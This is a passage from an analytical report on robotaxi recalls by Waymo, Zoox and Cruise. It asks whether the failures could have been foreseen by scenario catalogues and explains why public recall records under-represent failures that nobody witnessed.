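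An older set of collisions fits the usual pattern better. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. "Obstacle in the road" is a very basic catalogue entry. But a chain across a driveway is much harder to detect than a parked car, and both fall under the same entry if it doesn't record the obstacle's shape.

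### Recalls by other operators

Zoox recalled all of its robotaxis in July 2026 after one drove into an emergency fire scene hidden by smoke on 20 June (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on automated-vehicle companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Fire scenes and poor visibility are easy to list, and their combination is easy to predict because fires produce smoke. A method like the one behind ISO 34502 should lead engineers to this combination when they ask what could disturb the cameras.

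Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 after a crash in San Francisco the month before. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, but not when a person is under the car.

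An expert might well have listed both a pedestrian collision and a car pulling over after a crash, but as separate tests. The other companies' failures therefore look much like Waymo's, although two more operators are too few to represent the industry.

### What the catalogues lacked

The classifications below are judgements, and some cases could go under another heading.

| Case | What exposed it | Could experts have named the type? | Closest sense of "missing" |
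|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, August 2025 release | Field monitoring, media reports, citations | Yes, from traffic law | Lapsed pass |
| School bus, wrong remote answer | Video of the incident | Yes | Missing detail |
| Closed freeway lanes | Company reviews, then the state regulator | Yes | Missing combination |
| Flooded road | An incident with an empty car | Yes | Missing combination |
| Police hand signals | A collision | Yes | Missing detail |
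| Gates and chains | 16 collisions | Yes | Missing detail |
| Towed pickup | Two collisions | Only in part | Missing type |
| Smoke at a fire (Zoox) | An incident | Yes | Missing combination |
| Dragged pedestrian (Cruise) | A collision | Separately | Missing combination |

Engineers could have named most of these types in advance. They lacked a particular variant, a test of which rule should take priority, or a retest after a release. This suggests that a search for wholly unfamiliar driving would have found few of these problems. Waymo's engineers discovered the August 2025 fault when they noticed that a familiar event was becoming more common, and they could count it only because it already had a name.

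Conflicts between rules deserve more coverage than they usually get in scenario catalogues. "Don't obstruct a bus" and "wait for a school bus" are both sensible rules, and the failure occurred when the software applied them at once. A team could look for such conflicts by pairing the system's rules instead of traffic conditions. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, few enough for people to check whether any pair could require opposite actions. A learned system may have no explicit list of rules, but engineers can still write down what it is supposed to do and pair those requirements.

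The Texas law and Waymo's construction category both existed before the failures, which partly answers the objection that almost any scenario looks easy to name in hindsight. But the companies' internal catalogues are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they included a closed lane next to another hazard, or an officer who disappears behind a van. A broad category such as "construction" also does little to help an engineer predict which construction zones will cause trouble.

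### Failures that never reach a filing

Recall filings cover only failures that somebody noticed and the company then treated as a safety defect, so the scenario types they list probably look more important than they are. School buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing them, and road workers see a car that enters their site. If a robotaxi passes a cyclist too closely at night, the cyclist may be the only witness.

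Suppose a fleet commits 100 school-bus violations, which are a listed type of failure, and has 100 equally serious failures of types that nobody has listed. If cameras and witnesses expose 30 of the bus violations but only two of the unlisted failures, listed types make up 94% of the failures in the public record, although their true share is 50%.

NHTSA recognised part of this problem in October 2025. It had a single media report of an incident, but Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

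Collisions are much harder to overlook, because companies have to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before the impact. This type of scenario wasn't missing, since a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a standard test. The collision doesn't by itself show that the software was at fault, because a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

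A fault like the one with low trailers can also stay hidden because its effects are spread across several scenario types. Each incident looks like an isolated mistake, so nobody files a recall for "low trailers" until someone connects the incidents. Mining by failure is meant to find this kind of pattern, which is the kind least likely to appear in the public record.

A regulator could reduce the bias by having people review a random sample of driving, but this would mainly reveal frequent mistakes. If a fleet drives two million miles a week, a failure that happens once every million miles would appear in a 0.1% sample only about once in ten years.
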